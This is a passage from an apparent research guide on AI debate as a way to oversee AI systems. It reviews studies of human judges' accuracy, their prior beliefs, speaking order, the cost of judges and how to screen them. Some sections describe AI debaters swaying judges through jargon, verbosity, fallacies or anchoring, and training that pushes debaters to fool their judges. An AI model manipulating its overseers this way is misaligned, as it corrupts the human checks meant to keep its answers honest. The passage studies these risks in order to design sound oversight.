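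Each judge first said whether the claim was true or false, then read three rounds of argument, asking questions along the way. Two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote the arguments in debate, and one copy wrote them in consultancy. The models could cite reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges couldn't check the pages. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Gap between final accuracies |
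|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The 15.2 points are the gap between mainstream judges' final accuracy in debate and their final accuracy in consultancy, although the paper's abstract presents the figure as an improvement in their accuracy. Debate helped both groups about equally, raising mainstream judges' accuracy by 6.9 points and sceptics' by 7.0. The sceptics' gap was smaller, at 4.7 points, because consultancy made them more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate. That gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups' gaps (p = 0.13).

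Before the debate, sceptics were right about 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%, so a judge's general opinion of the pandemic barely predicted whether they would get a particular claim right. The study shows that debate works about equally well for people with opposed views, but it is a weak test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, because sceptics started out right in most sessions.

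The judges also differed between conditions. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were thus a selected group with several sessions of practice, which may explain some of the 10-point gap. Comparing the same 51 people in both conditions would remove the effect of selection but not of practice. The 6.9-point gain within debate doesn't depend on the consultancy sessions, but better judges may also gain more from a debate.

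The consultancy results suggest that these judges deferred too easily more often than they were stubborn. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, the judge switched 74.7% of the time. Judges were more likely to end up wrong when the consultant shared their initial error, which they corrected in only 18.9% of sessions.

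Hearing an opposing side seems to have helped judges keep their correct answers. Mainstream judges dropped a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, but their Brier score was better in debate (0.231) than in consultancy (0.335). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

### Mistaken beliefs about technology

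Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a judge's general belief would matter more. They picked ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about and wrote one true and one false general statement about each. For supersonic aircraft, the false statement was that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then wrote ten specific questions per topic. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who believes the false statement will probably choose the second answer. Across the experiments with people, judges' specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time.

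The judges came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and each judged only once, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect another. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each debater had to keep its arguments consistent with the general statement on its side, and neither had information about what the judge believed. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with the right and the wrong general belief, and removed responses at random where one group was too large. They wrote the questions themselves, and no domain experts checked them.

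| General belief | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% (47 judges) | 60.4% → 58.3% (48 judges) |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% (45 judges) | 37.5% → 34.4% (32 judges) |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% (92 judges) | 51.3% → 48.8% (80 judges) |

The overall rise in accuracy with debate was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), but the rise within each belief group was not. Judges with the wrong general belief improved a lot but were still less than 50% accurate after debate.

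#### Was the rise only a recovery from a bad start?

The debate group began at 41.3% accuracy, below chance and ten points below the consultancy group. Neither group had read anything yet, so the protocols can't have caused the difference. Part of the difference comes from the larger share of judges in the debate group who held the wrong general belief (49% compared with 40%), and the rest is probably luck. A group that guessed unluckily tends to do better when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between (regression to the mean). Across all the human experiments, judges averaged 48.5% before reading anything. If the debate group had only returned to that average, it would have gained 7.2 of its 16.3 points.

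Drift alone doesn't explain why judges switched answers. Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If judges were just guessing again, they would have switched at about the same rate in both directions, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.008 on Fisher's exact test). In consultancy the two rates were 41% and 44%, which is consistent with guessing again.

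A larger group of 232 other judges read the debates alone before joining discussion panels. Their accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.1%, and since they didn't start unusually low, the gain can't be put down to recovery from an unlucky start. The gain of 7.8 points is about half the headline figure and close to the 6.9 points in the COVID-19 study. It is significant when the two sets of panel judges are pooled (p ≈ 0.03), but not for either set alone after correction. Someone planning a similar experiment should expect a gain of 7 to 10 points, not 16.

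#### Did debate beat consultancy?

The final accuracies, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, don't differ significantly (p ≈ 0.25). With so few judges, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The belief groups were also unbalanced in consultancy, and giving both groups equal weight widens the gap from 9 points to 11, which is still not significant (p ≈ 0.14). Confirming a gap of 9 points would take about 490 judges per condition.

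The debate group's scores rose about 19 points more than the consultant group's, a statistically significant difference by the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected). But the debate group started lower, which inflates the difference in gains. The experiment is decent evidence that people judge better after reading a debate than before it, but weak evidence that they end up judging better than they would with a consultant.

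Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions. It may well, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

Judges' growing confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In consultancy, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

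### When the judge's opinion is about the AI

A judge with no opinion on the question may still have a prior belief about the model. People who judge a strong AI system usually expect it to be right, so if they know or can guess which answer it prefers, they start out favouring that answer. If a model is right 75% of the time, the starting odds for its answer are 3 to 1.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put people in this position in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that an AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions so that it answered three in four correctly.

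In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a chatbot and answered again. Their final accuracy was 71%, less than the 75% they would have got by copying the chatbot's answers. Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which resembles one round of debate. This group's overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%), though they moved less toward the chatbot's answer in general. They also did better when the chatbot was wrong, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis with one such question per person.

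The second study gave people much more time. After seeing the AI's answer, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of them also had a list of AI-generated questions to look into, which didn't help. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

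Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that misleading evidence is easier to find on questions that an AI gets wrong, so someone with no answer in mind might have found it too. A small group who researched the same questions without any AI answer was right 73% of the time, about the same as the others. The group had only ten members, but two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. A larger study comparing people with and without the AI's answer, on only the questions it got wrong, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

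Neither study was a full debate, because the two sides did not reply to each other. When running debates, it is sensible to hide which answer the model would have given by default. If the debaters choose their own answers, judges may assume that the opening answer is the model's real opinion, so it is worth asking the judges afterwards whether they guessed which answer was the default.

### Recording, balancing and reporting beliefs

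1. Before the debate, ask each judge for an opinion on the wider topic as well as a probability for each answer. The COVID-19 study shows why both are necessary, since sceptics and mainstream judges were almost equally accurate on the specific claims.
2. Ask whether the judge or someone close to them has direct experience of the matter, and record this separately.
3. Recruit until there are enough judges on each side, then assign them to debate or consultancy at random within each belief group. This avoids both the selection in the COVID-19 study and the imbalance in Carro and colleagues' consultancy group.
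4. Don't tell the debaters what the judge believes, unless they will know it in real use.
5. Have some judges answer twice with no debate in between. Their change shows how much of the others' gain is regression to the mean.
6. For each belief group, report the accuracy before and after and the number of switches in each direction. Say whether a figure is a gain over time or a gap between conditions.

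People may defend an opinion once they have stated it, so asking judges for their beliefs first could bias their verdicts. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and Hedrih reports that the order didn't seem to affect the ratings. That may not hold for verdicts, so a tester could skip the opening question for a random fifth of the judges and see whether their final accuracy differs.

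Screening for beliefs can require surveying many more people than will serve as judges. The COVID-19 researchers surveyed nearly ten people for every judge they used, partly because they also filtered for the quality of the answers. Detecting a difference between two belief groups also takes about four times as many verdicts as detecting an overall effect of the same size, because each group supplies only half the data and both estimates are uncertain.

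Separate figures for each belief group are still useful, because the judges in real use won't be evenly split. In Carro and colleagues' debates, an equal mix of the two groups gives a final accuracy of about 57%. If 80% of judges held the right general belief, the same figures would imply 65%. If only 20% did, they would imply about 50%, which is no better than chance.

### Disputes about values

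All of these scores require a known correct answer, which exists for factual questions such as whether masks block aerosols. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a government should require masks, because that question is partly about values. A debate may change a judge's mind about such a question, but nobody can mark the new opinion as correct.

This limits what experiments can show, because the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs often have no answer key. Carro and colleagues avoided such topics for that reason. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did use subjective questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. The researchers measured how persuasive the debaters were when they argued for or against their own views, and found that the judge's prior beliefs also had a significant influence.

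Splitting a question into its factual parts and its value judgment often helps. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on how much the ban would reduce pollution and how many customers the shops would lose. Judges can answer those factual questions first, and the tester can score them wherever a reliable answer exists. The judges then weigh residents' health against shopkeepers' income, and for that judgment the tester should report how each group of judges voted instead of an accuracy score.

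On a factual question, the mix of beliefs among the judges affects how well the tester measures accuracy but not which answer is right, whereas on a question of values it can decide the verdict. If developers train a model on such verdicts, whoever chose the judges has in effect chosen whose values the model learns, and should say who the judges were and why they were chosen.

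## How to check whether presentation sways the verdict

Presentation can sway judges, just as prior beliefs can. A long or technical speech may seem better supported than a short, plain one, and the side that speaks first may get more credit than it deserves. To check for this, a tester has to change the presentation and see whether the verdicts change. Questioning judges beforehand can't reveal it, because people rarely know which styles sway them.

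### Moving the style from one side to the other

The test needs two versions of each debate, with the same facts and two answers. The side with the right answer uses the style being tested, such as heavy jargon, in one version, and the side with the wrong answer uses it in the other. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, the project page for the main experiment of this kind, describes the question as whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves to the other side.

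A test needs to give the style to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. Suppose judges are right in 70% of plain debates, and in 60% when the wrong side uses jargon. The jargon may have attracted them to that side, or it may have made the debate so hard to follow that more of them guessed. Debates where the right side uses jargon can distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy rises to 80% in those debates, jargon attracts judges, and if it falls to 60% again, jargon confuses them.

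If jargon attracts judges, their accuracy might rise from 70% to 80% when the correct side uses it and fall to 60% when the incorrect side does. Across equal numbers of both, the average would still be 70%, so the tester has to compare verdicts by which side used the jargon.

### Four styles in detective stories

Liu and colleagues ran this test with 369 people recruited online. Each judged one of 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the stories, and they earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. Four of the debates were plain. In the other 64, one side used one of four styles, and for every story the right and wrong sides used each style equally often.

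| Style | What the judge reads | Shift toward the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Arguments built around the facts from that side's opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | More words and detail than the argument needs | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
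| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The 8.6-point figure understates the effect of moving a style from one speaker to the other. Judges chose the first speaker in 67% of debates when the first speaker used the style, and in 50% when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of that 17-point gap, as the shift in each direction from the midpoint. Using a style multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. A style is not evidence of who committed the crime, so a perfect judge would have given it a likelihood ratio of 1.

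Average accuracy was 51.4% in the plain debates and 51.5% in the others. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that style made no difference.

The overall effect is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but no single style's effect is, because only about 75 people judged each one. By the usual standards, detecting a 17-point gap takes about 250 verdicts per style, 125 with the style on each side. The experiment also gives no evidence that one style works better than another. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the wordy speeches included an extra supporting reason, which may have swayed some judges.

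It's also unclear whether the styles help both speakers. In the plain debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a style. Only second speakers did better with a style than in the plain debates. This could easily be chance, since there were only 72 plain verdicts, but a side that already has an advantage may gain little more from style.

#### Would the effect be as large in real debates?

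Liu and colleagues kept a styled debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the styled side and moved none away. Unscreened debates would probably sway people less. But training also favours whatever wins verdicts, so the screened debates may be a fair guide to what a trained debater would produce. AI judges are an imperfect screen, because they are not persuaded by the same things as people. Khan and colleagues found that two weaker models, which AI judges had rated far apart in persuasiveness, produced very similar results with human judges.

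The opponent's speeches also stayed the same whether or not the other side used a style. In a real debate, an honest opponent might reduce the effect by telling the judge that the jargon adds nothing, though a dishonest debater might increase it by adapting its style to the judge.

Finally, the 8.6-point figure may not apply to other kinds of question, because these judges were close to guessing, and people who can't decide on the evidence are easier to sway. Suppose the styles had multiplied the odds by the same 1.44 among judges who were right 88% of the time, like those in Khan and colleagues' debates. Their accuracy would have been about 91% with the style on the right side and 84% with it on the wrong side, a gap of 8 points instead of 17.

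### Do judges notice?

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether the debate had contained biased argument. In the styled debates, 55% said yes, but so did 49% in the plain ones. In the styled debates, 30% correctly named the side that had used a style, and 11% correctly named both the side and the style. They recognised verbosity most often, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other styles. Some of the 30% probably guessed, since nearly half the judges of plain debates reported bias that wasn't there.

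Judges who correctly identified which side used the style had voted for that side less often than the other judges had (48% compared with 63%). Noticing a style may protect people from it, but the judges were asked after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased.

Noticing the style also didn't make judges more accurate. Of those who named the styled side, 52% gave the right verdict, compared with 51% of the others. A good judge would ignore the style and weigh the content, because the styled side was right half the time and marking it down for its style loses about as many correct verdicts as it gains.

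Liu and colleagues asked judges about their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the particular bias. None of these was associated with higher accuracy or with consistent resistance to the styles. Judges who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% compared with 58%), though with so many comparisons this may be chance. Knowing about a bias made no difference to whether judges followed it, so it isn't worth asking applicants whether they are familiar with cognitive biases. Confidence wasn't a good guide to accuracy either, as the 107 most confident judges were right less than half the time.

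### Does it matter who speaks first?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so having the last word apparently didn't help the second speaker. In the plain debates alone, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Liu and colleagues never changed the speaking order within a story. The true side opened in two stories and spoke second in the other two, so the comparison is also between different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side opened, and 51% and 29% in the stories where it spoke second. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the true side opened in the two easiest stories. Liu and colleagues report p < 0.001, but that calculation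 treats the judges as the sample, when there were only four stories. The style result doesn't have this problem, because they swapped the styles between the two sides within each story.

The AI judges used for screening provide a rough check. They read the same four plain debates and got 5 of 12 verdicts right on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. The first pair was therefore not easier for every kind of judge, which makes a real order effect among people somewhat more likely. The AI judges also chose the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts, while people mostly chose the first.

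A larger experiment with an AI judge found a preference for the second speaker too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and opinion questions in pairs, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. The questions had no right answers, so the result shows the judge's preference but doesn't measure its accuracy. Part of that preference may be deserved, because the second speaker could answer the first in every round and nobody could answer the final speech.

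Order doesn't favour the same position in every setup. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found that the first speaker had the most influence when AI agents discussed a question and then voted, with no judge. Khan and colleagues' human judges showed very little preference for either position in debates, but a larger one when they had to answer without a debate. This may be because order matters most when judges have little other information. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations and were usually right, while Liu and colleagues' judges were right about half the time.

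Reversing the order within each story would show whether order sways human judges. Until someone does this, testers should balance the order because it may matter, without assuming which side benefits.

### How much does persuasive skill matter?

One debater may also be better at persuading. Carro and colleagues (2025) measured this in debates where both sides wrote at the same time. OpenAI's o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Every model argued both sides of each question, so the wins can't be due to o3 having the easier answers. If a stronger model argued for the wrong answer against a weaker one, a judge could pick that answer even if neither model used any trick of style. Having two copies of the same model debate each other avoids this problem.

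The models were also more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. But another model, GPT-5-chat, comparing single arguments, usually rated the ones against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. An argument can therefore look better on its own and still be less likely to win a debate. All the judges were AI models, so the results may not carry over to people.

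### Changing the format of the debate

#### Simultaneous speeches

If both debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round, neither gets an extra reply or the last word. Khan and colleagues used this format throughout, and Michael and colleagues used it for the opening speeches, after which the debaters took turns. Carro and colleagues (2026) chose it for their human judges because the second speaker had an advantage in the 2025 experiment.

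None of these teams tested whether the format reduces order effects among people. The 2025 experiment used both formats, but its results for the second speaker cover only debates in which the models took turns. The best evidence that the format reduces order effects is that Khan and colleagues' human judges showed little preference for either position, but their debates also differed from Liu and colleagues' in many other ways.

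#### Showing both orders

Even when the speeches are simultaneous, the judge has to read one first. To check whether the order matters, a tester can show half the judges one order and half the other. Simultaneous speeches are easy to swap because neither refers to the other speech from that round. When debaters take turns, swapping the speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the tester has to run a second debate with the other side opening.

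An AI judge can read the debate in both orders, but with human judges, each order needs a different person. This requires no extra judges if several people are already judging the debate.

Kenton and colleagues tried both orders with AI judges and found little effect on accuracy. That makes sense, because swapping the order gives both sides the advantage equally often but doesn't remove it from any single verdict. If a judge is right 63% of the time in one order and 41% in the other, its average accuracy is still 52%.

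Swapping the order means the errors no longer all favour the same position, so a model can't learn to win by speaking first. When the two orders produce different verdicts, the debate is too close for either verdict to be trusted. A judge's confidence can't replace this check. Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict after a swap and was still more than 98% confident.

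#### Word limits and quotations

Word limits are the simplest protection against verbosity. Khan and colleagues introduced strict ones after a tournament in which debaters wrote 100, 200 or 300 words per speech and the AI judge favoured the longer speeches. They also tried limits of about 100 and about 300 words with human judges, and always gave both sides the same limit. Across all their trial runs, human accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%. The exact limit therefore seems to matter less than giving both sides the same one.

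A more drastic change is to remove the debaters' own words. In a trial with AI judges, Khan and colleagues let the debaters show only quotations from the story. Accuracy was much higher than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments had helped the wrong side more. People may judge in a similar way, since 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. But removing the arguments only works when the debaters can quote a text that contains the answer, and a debate about whether a proof is valid or a plan is safe needs arguments.

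#### Pointing judges to physical evidence

Liu and colleagues also read the explanations that 242 judges gave for their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, since nobody told the judges what to look for.

The link between relying on physical evidence and reaching the right verdict also comes almost entirely from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which high-heel marks in a carpet identified the culprit. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% compared with 76%). Only three judges mentioned physical evidence in the remaining two stories.

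Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from style either. In styled debates, 69% of the judges who relied on it sided with the styled side. An instruction to look for physical clues would have helped with the necklace because the answer happened to depend on one, but a tester who writes such an instruction after seeing the answers is giving the judges a hint.

#### Checklists

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They didn't test this, but they say similar aids have made different judges' decisions more alike in courtrooms. More agreement would help with random errors, but a checklist could also lead every judge to the same wrong answer. GPT-5-chat's ratings are a reason for caution, because on clarity and supporting evidence, both natural checklist items, it favoured the arguments that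 debaters found harder to win with.

Testing a checklist would mean repeating the style experiment with and without it and comparing the two gaps. It would take about 1,000 verdicts to show that the checklist removed a 17-point gap, and about 4,000 to show that it halved the gap. Equal word limits and balanced speaking orders cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to adopt them first and then pay for a large test of whatever style effects remain.

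## How to find enough judges and screen them

A developer who trains AI systems by debate may need far more verdicts than any experiment has collected. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell say that training might require thousands or tens of thousands of people to make millions of short judgments, possibly tens of millions. In her 2018 talk, Askell compared this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing nearly five million games.

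After the talk, someone asked how to collect that many judgments from the public without attracting trolls. Askell answered that the judges should be vetted, because extra data from heavily biased or dishonest people may not help.

### What a million verdicts would cost

Judges in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes per session. At that pace, a million debates would take about 183,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work, and would cost $3.3 million at $18 an hour. That hourly rate is realistic for lay judges, since the study's screening survey paid about $16 an hour, before the recruitment platform's fees added another third.

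Specialists usually cost more. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade AI output, advertises an average rate of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Rates also vary widely for similar work. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares job advertisements across hiring platforms, listed rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying one.

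| Judges | Hourly rate | Cost of one verdict | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | $18 | $3.30 | $3.3 million |
| Law, medicine and finance, lowest-paying platform | $24 | $4.40 | $4.4 million |
| Mercor's average | $86 | $15.77 | $15.8 million |
| Law, medicine and finance, highest-paying platform | $300 | $55.00 | $55 million |

These figures assume short debates with one judge each. A debate over a long piece of code could easily take an hour, which would multiply every total by more than five.

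A large AI company could afford most of these sums, and it could probably find the people too. Fortune reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and pays its experts about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that pays for about 23,000 hours of work a day, enough to judge a million short debates in eight days. So qualified people are available in the numbers Irving and Askell had in mind, but a developer can't easily hire people who have shown that they judge debates well.

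Highly accurate judges are worth paying for. If errors are random and independent, matching one judge who is right 84% of the time takes a majority vote among about two dozen judges who are each right 60% of the time. Two dozen verdicts from judges paid $18 an hour cost about $79, five times as much as one verdict from a judge paid $86 an hour. But a judge who charges $86 an hour may not be right 84% of the time, and finding out requires a test.

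### Where researchers have found judges

The COVID-19 researchers recruited on Prolific, where 39,736 people met their basic requirements for language, residence and opinion on vaccines. They surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 and chose 68. The survey cost $1,973 including fees, or about $29 for each person chosen.

The researchers selected people who had clear beliefs on one side or the other and gave careful, consistent answers. They didn't select for accuracy, so this isn't evidence that one person in ten is a good judge. Screening this strict also shrinks a pool quickly. To get 10,000 judges at the same rate, a developer would have to survey about 96,000 people, more than twice as many as were eligible.

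Michael and colleagues looked for skill at arguing instead. Twelve of their 19 participants were university debaters with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were on the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The researchers paid everyone by the hour regardless of score and used leaderboards to motivate them.

This group did well, and the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of debates between people. But there were only about eight such debates per participant, so luck explains a good part of the spread. Nobody gave the same debates to people without debating experience, so we can't tell whether that experience helped. The group also produced data slowly, completing 413 sessions between February and August 2023, partly because the same people had to write the arguments.

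### Screening with test debates

The obvious way to screen candidates is to give them debates on questions with known answers and keep those who score well. Background questions are a poor substitute, since Liu and colleagues found that neither confidence nor debating experience was associated with higher accuracy.

Short tests let some weak judges through. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. A candidate who is right 60% of the time passes with probability

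$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{20-k}\approx 0.05.$$

If a weak applicant has a 5% chance of passing the test, the share of weak judges among those hired depends on how many applicants are weak. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are right 84% of the time and 900 are right 60% of the time. About 79 of the good judges and 46 of the weak ones pass, so more than a third of the people hired are weak judges. A second test with 20 new debates leaves about 63 good judges and 2 weak ones.

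| True accuracy | Passes one test (16 of 20) | Passes one longer test (32 of 40) | Passes two short tests (16 of 20 in each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 24% | 11% | 6% |
| 84% | 79% | 82% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% | 92% |

Mediocre judges are harder to screen out than bad ones. Someone who is right 70% of the time has nearly a one in four chance of passing a single short test. The longer test rejects fewer good judges than two short ones, but every applicant has to take all of it, whereas only those who pass the first short test take the second.

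A tester can save more time by stopping each test at the fifth mistake, because the candidate can then no longer get 16 out of 20 right. A candidate who is right 60% of the time makes a fifth mistake after about 12 debates on average. With this rule, screening the 1,000 applicants takes about 15,000 judgments, or 2,760 hours. At $18 an hour, that costs roughly $50,000, or $760 for each judge kept.

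The two tests also reject 37 of the 100 good judges. A developer short of judges may want to allow retakes, but three attempts at the first test raise a 60% judge's chance of passing from 5% to 14%. People who sign up again under a new name get the same advantage.

Passing scores also exaggerate how good the successful candidates are. Judges who are normally right 60% of the time but pass the first test score 82% on it on average, and are then right 60% of the time in later debates. To measure the final pool's accuracy, the tester needs scores that weren't used to select the judges. The tester can get these by mixing a few debates with known answers into the judges' ordinary work, which also catches people who start well and then stop paying attention.

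Screening judges on their written explanations doesn't require questions with known answers, but the evidence for it is weak. Liu and colleagues classified 194 explanations from debates in which one side used a manipulative style. Nineteen judges mentioned a flaw in somebody's reasoning, and 47% of them sided with the manipulative debater, compared with 64% of the 162 judges who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, requiring candidates to mention a flaw would reject about nine in ten, and judges who resist a manipulative style can still choose the wrong answer.

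### How a filter can bias the pool

Irving and Askell suggest screening candidates by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. They prefer filters that don't depend on knowing the right answer, since developers will eventually want judges for questions whose answers nobody knows. But they warn that any filter could make the pool less balanced.

Comparing candidates with one another is the riskiest of these methods. Suppose 60 out of 100 candidates share a misconception that makes them get a certain kind of question wrong. A filter that selects for agreement with the majority keeps those 60 and removes the 40 who were right. The remaining judges agree more than the full group did, which makes the filter look successful.

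Known answers prevent that, but the choice of questions can still favour one group. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were right after a debate 70% of the time if they held the correct general belief about the topic and 44% of the time if they held the wrong one. At those rates, if one group's beliefs pointed to the right answer on every question of a 20-question test, about a quarter of that group would pass, compared with roughly one in 900 of the other. If equal numbers of questions favoured each group, both would pass at the same rate. Testers should compare pass rates between groups before they use a test, because the imbalance may be hard to see from the questions alone. The COVID-19 claims would have been fairly safe to use, because sceptics and mainstream judges finished within about two points of each other.

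Selecting judges for thoughtful, well-written answers may favour educated people and fluent writers. The COVID-19 researchers selected their debate judges this way, and they acknowledge that the judges did not represent the US population. An unrepresentative pool matters little if it only judges facts and the selected people are more accurate, but it matters a great deal if the same pool later judges questions of values, because the screening would have determined whose values count.

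### Superforecasters and superjudges

The best precedent for finding exceptional judges is the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers predicted world events. The project scored everyone's predictions over a season and picked roughly the top 2% as "superforecasters", regardless of their credentials.

According to Irving and Askell, the winners stayed accurate for several years. If luck had produced their scores, they would have dropped back toward the average the following year. They also seemed less prone to cognitive biases than other forecasters. Practice and working in teams together improved their forecasts, so some of their lasting advantage may have come from how the project treated them after selection.

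The "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hope for would do a similar job to forecasters, weighing incomplete evidence and giving a probability that a tester can score. But forecasts can be checked once the date arrives, while many of the questions that developers want to settle by debate will never have a confirmed answer. Superjudges would therefore have to be identified on questions with known answers. They would also face a problem that forecasters don't. Training pushes a debater toward whatever fools its particular judge, so a judge who did well against last year's debaters may not do well against next year's.

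It would also take a lot of debates to recognise a superjudge. If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation $\sigma$ around an average $p$, and each judges $n$ debates, the share of a judge's lead over the average that should survive a retest is about

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+p(1-p)/n}.$$

Suppose the average is 84% and the standard deviation is 5 points. After 20 debates, $R$ is 0.27, so a judge who scored 10 points above average will probably be less than 3 points above it next time. After 50 debates $R$ is 0.48, and after 200 it is 0.79. Identifying exceptional judges with any confidence would therefore take a couple of hundred debates, or nearly 40 hours, per judge. That much testing makes sense only for people who have already passed a shorter test.

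#### Does judging skill carry over between subjects?

Irving and Askell consider it crucial that judging skill carries over from one subject to another, because a developer can test judges only on subjects with known answers and has to trust them on the rest. They note that expertise often doesn't carry over, but think the ability to evaluate an argument might.

There is very little evidence on whether people who judge debates well in one subject also judge them well in another. Liu and colleagues found that familiarity with detective stories didn't help people judge debates about them, which fits the idea that judging skill is separate from subject knowledge. But it doesn't show that someone who judges debates about detective stories well would also judge debates about medical questions well.

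The experiment would cost only about $11,000 in pay for judges, at $18 an hour. A researcher could have the same people judge 50 debates in each of two subjects and check whether those who score well in one also score well in the other. Under the assumptions above, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of only about 0.48 even if the skill carried over completely, because luck affects both. Distinguishing that from no relationship takes about 32 judges, or 3,200 verdicts. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore not show that the skill is mostly specific to a subject.

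### Needing fewer or easier judgments

#### Checking a single step

Another approach is to ask less of each judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out an entire computation step by step. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $m$ steps, each combining two inputs, the judge needs to read at most

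$$\log_2 m+3$$

bits. The first term is Bob's pointer, and the other three bits are the step's two inputs and the result Alice gave. A million steps require about 23 bits, and doubling the length of the computation adds only one. No method can do much better on problems where every part of the input matters.

These bits are not verdicts, so a million training debates would still need a million verdicts. But each verdict could take seconds instead of minutes, because a person can read a pointer such as "step 4,812" at a glance and then has one small thing to check. The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. With a real judge, a mistake in that one check could make the whole verdict wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models work this way and what happens when the steps involve human judgment.

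#### Arguments that survive small errors

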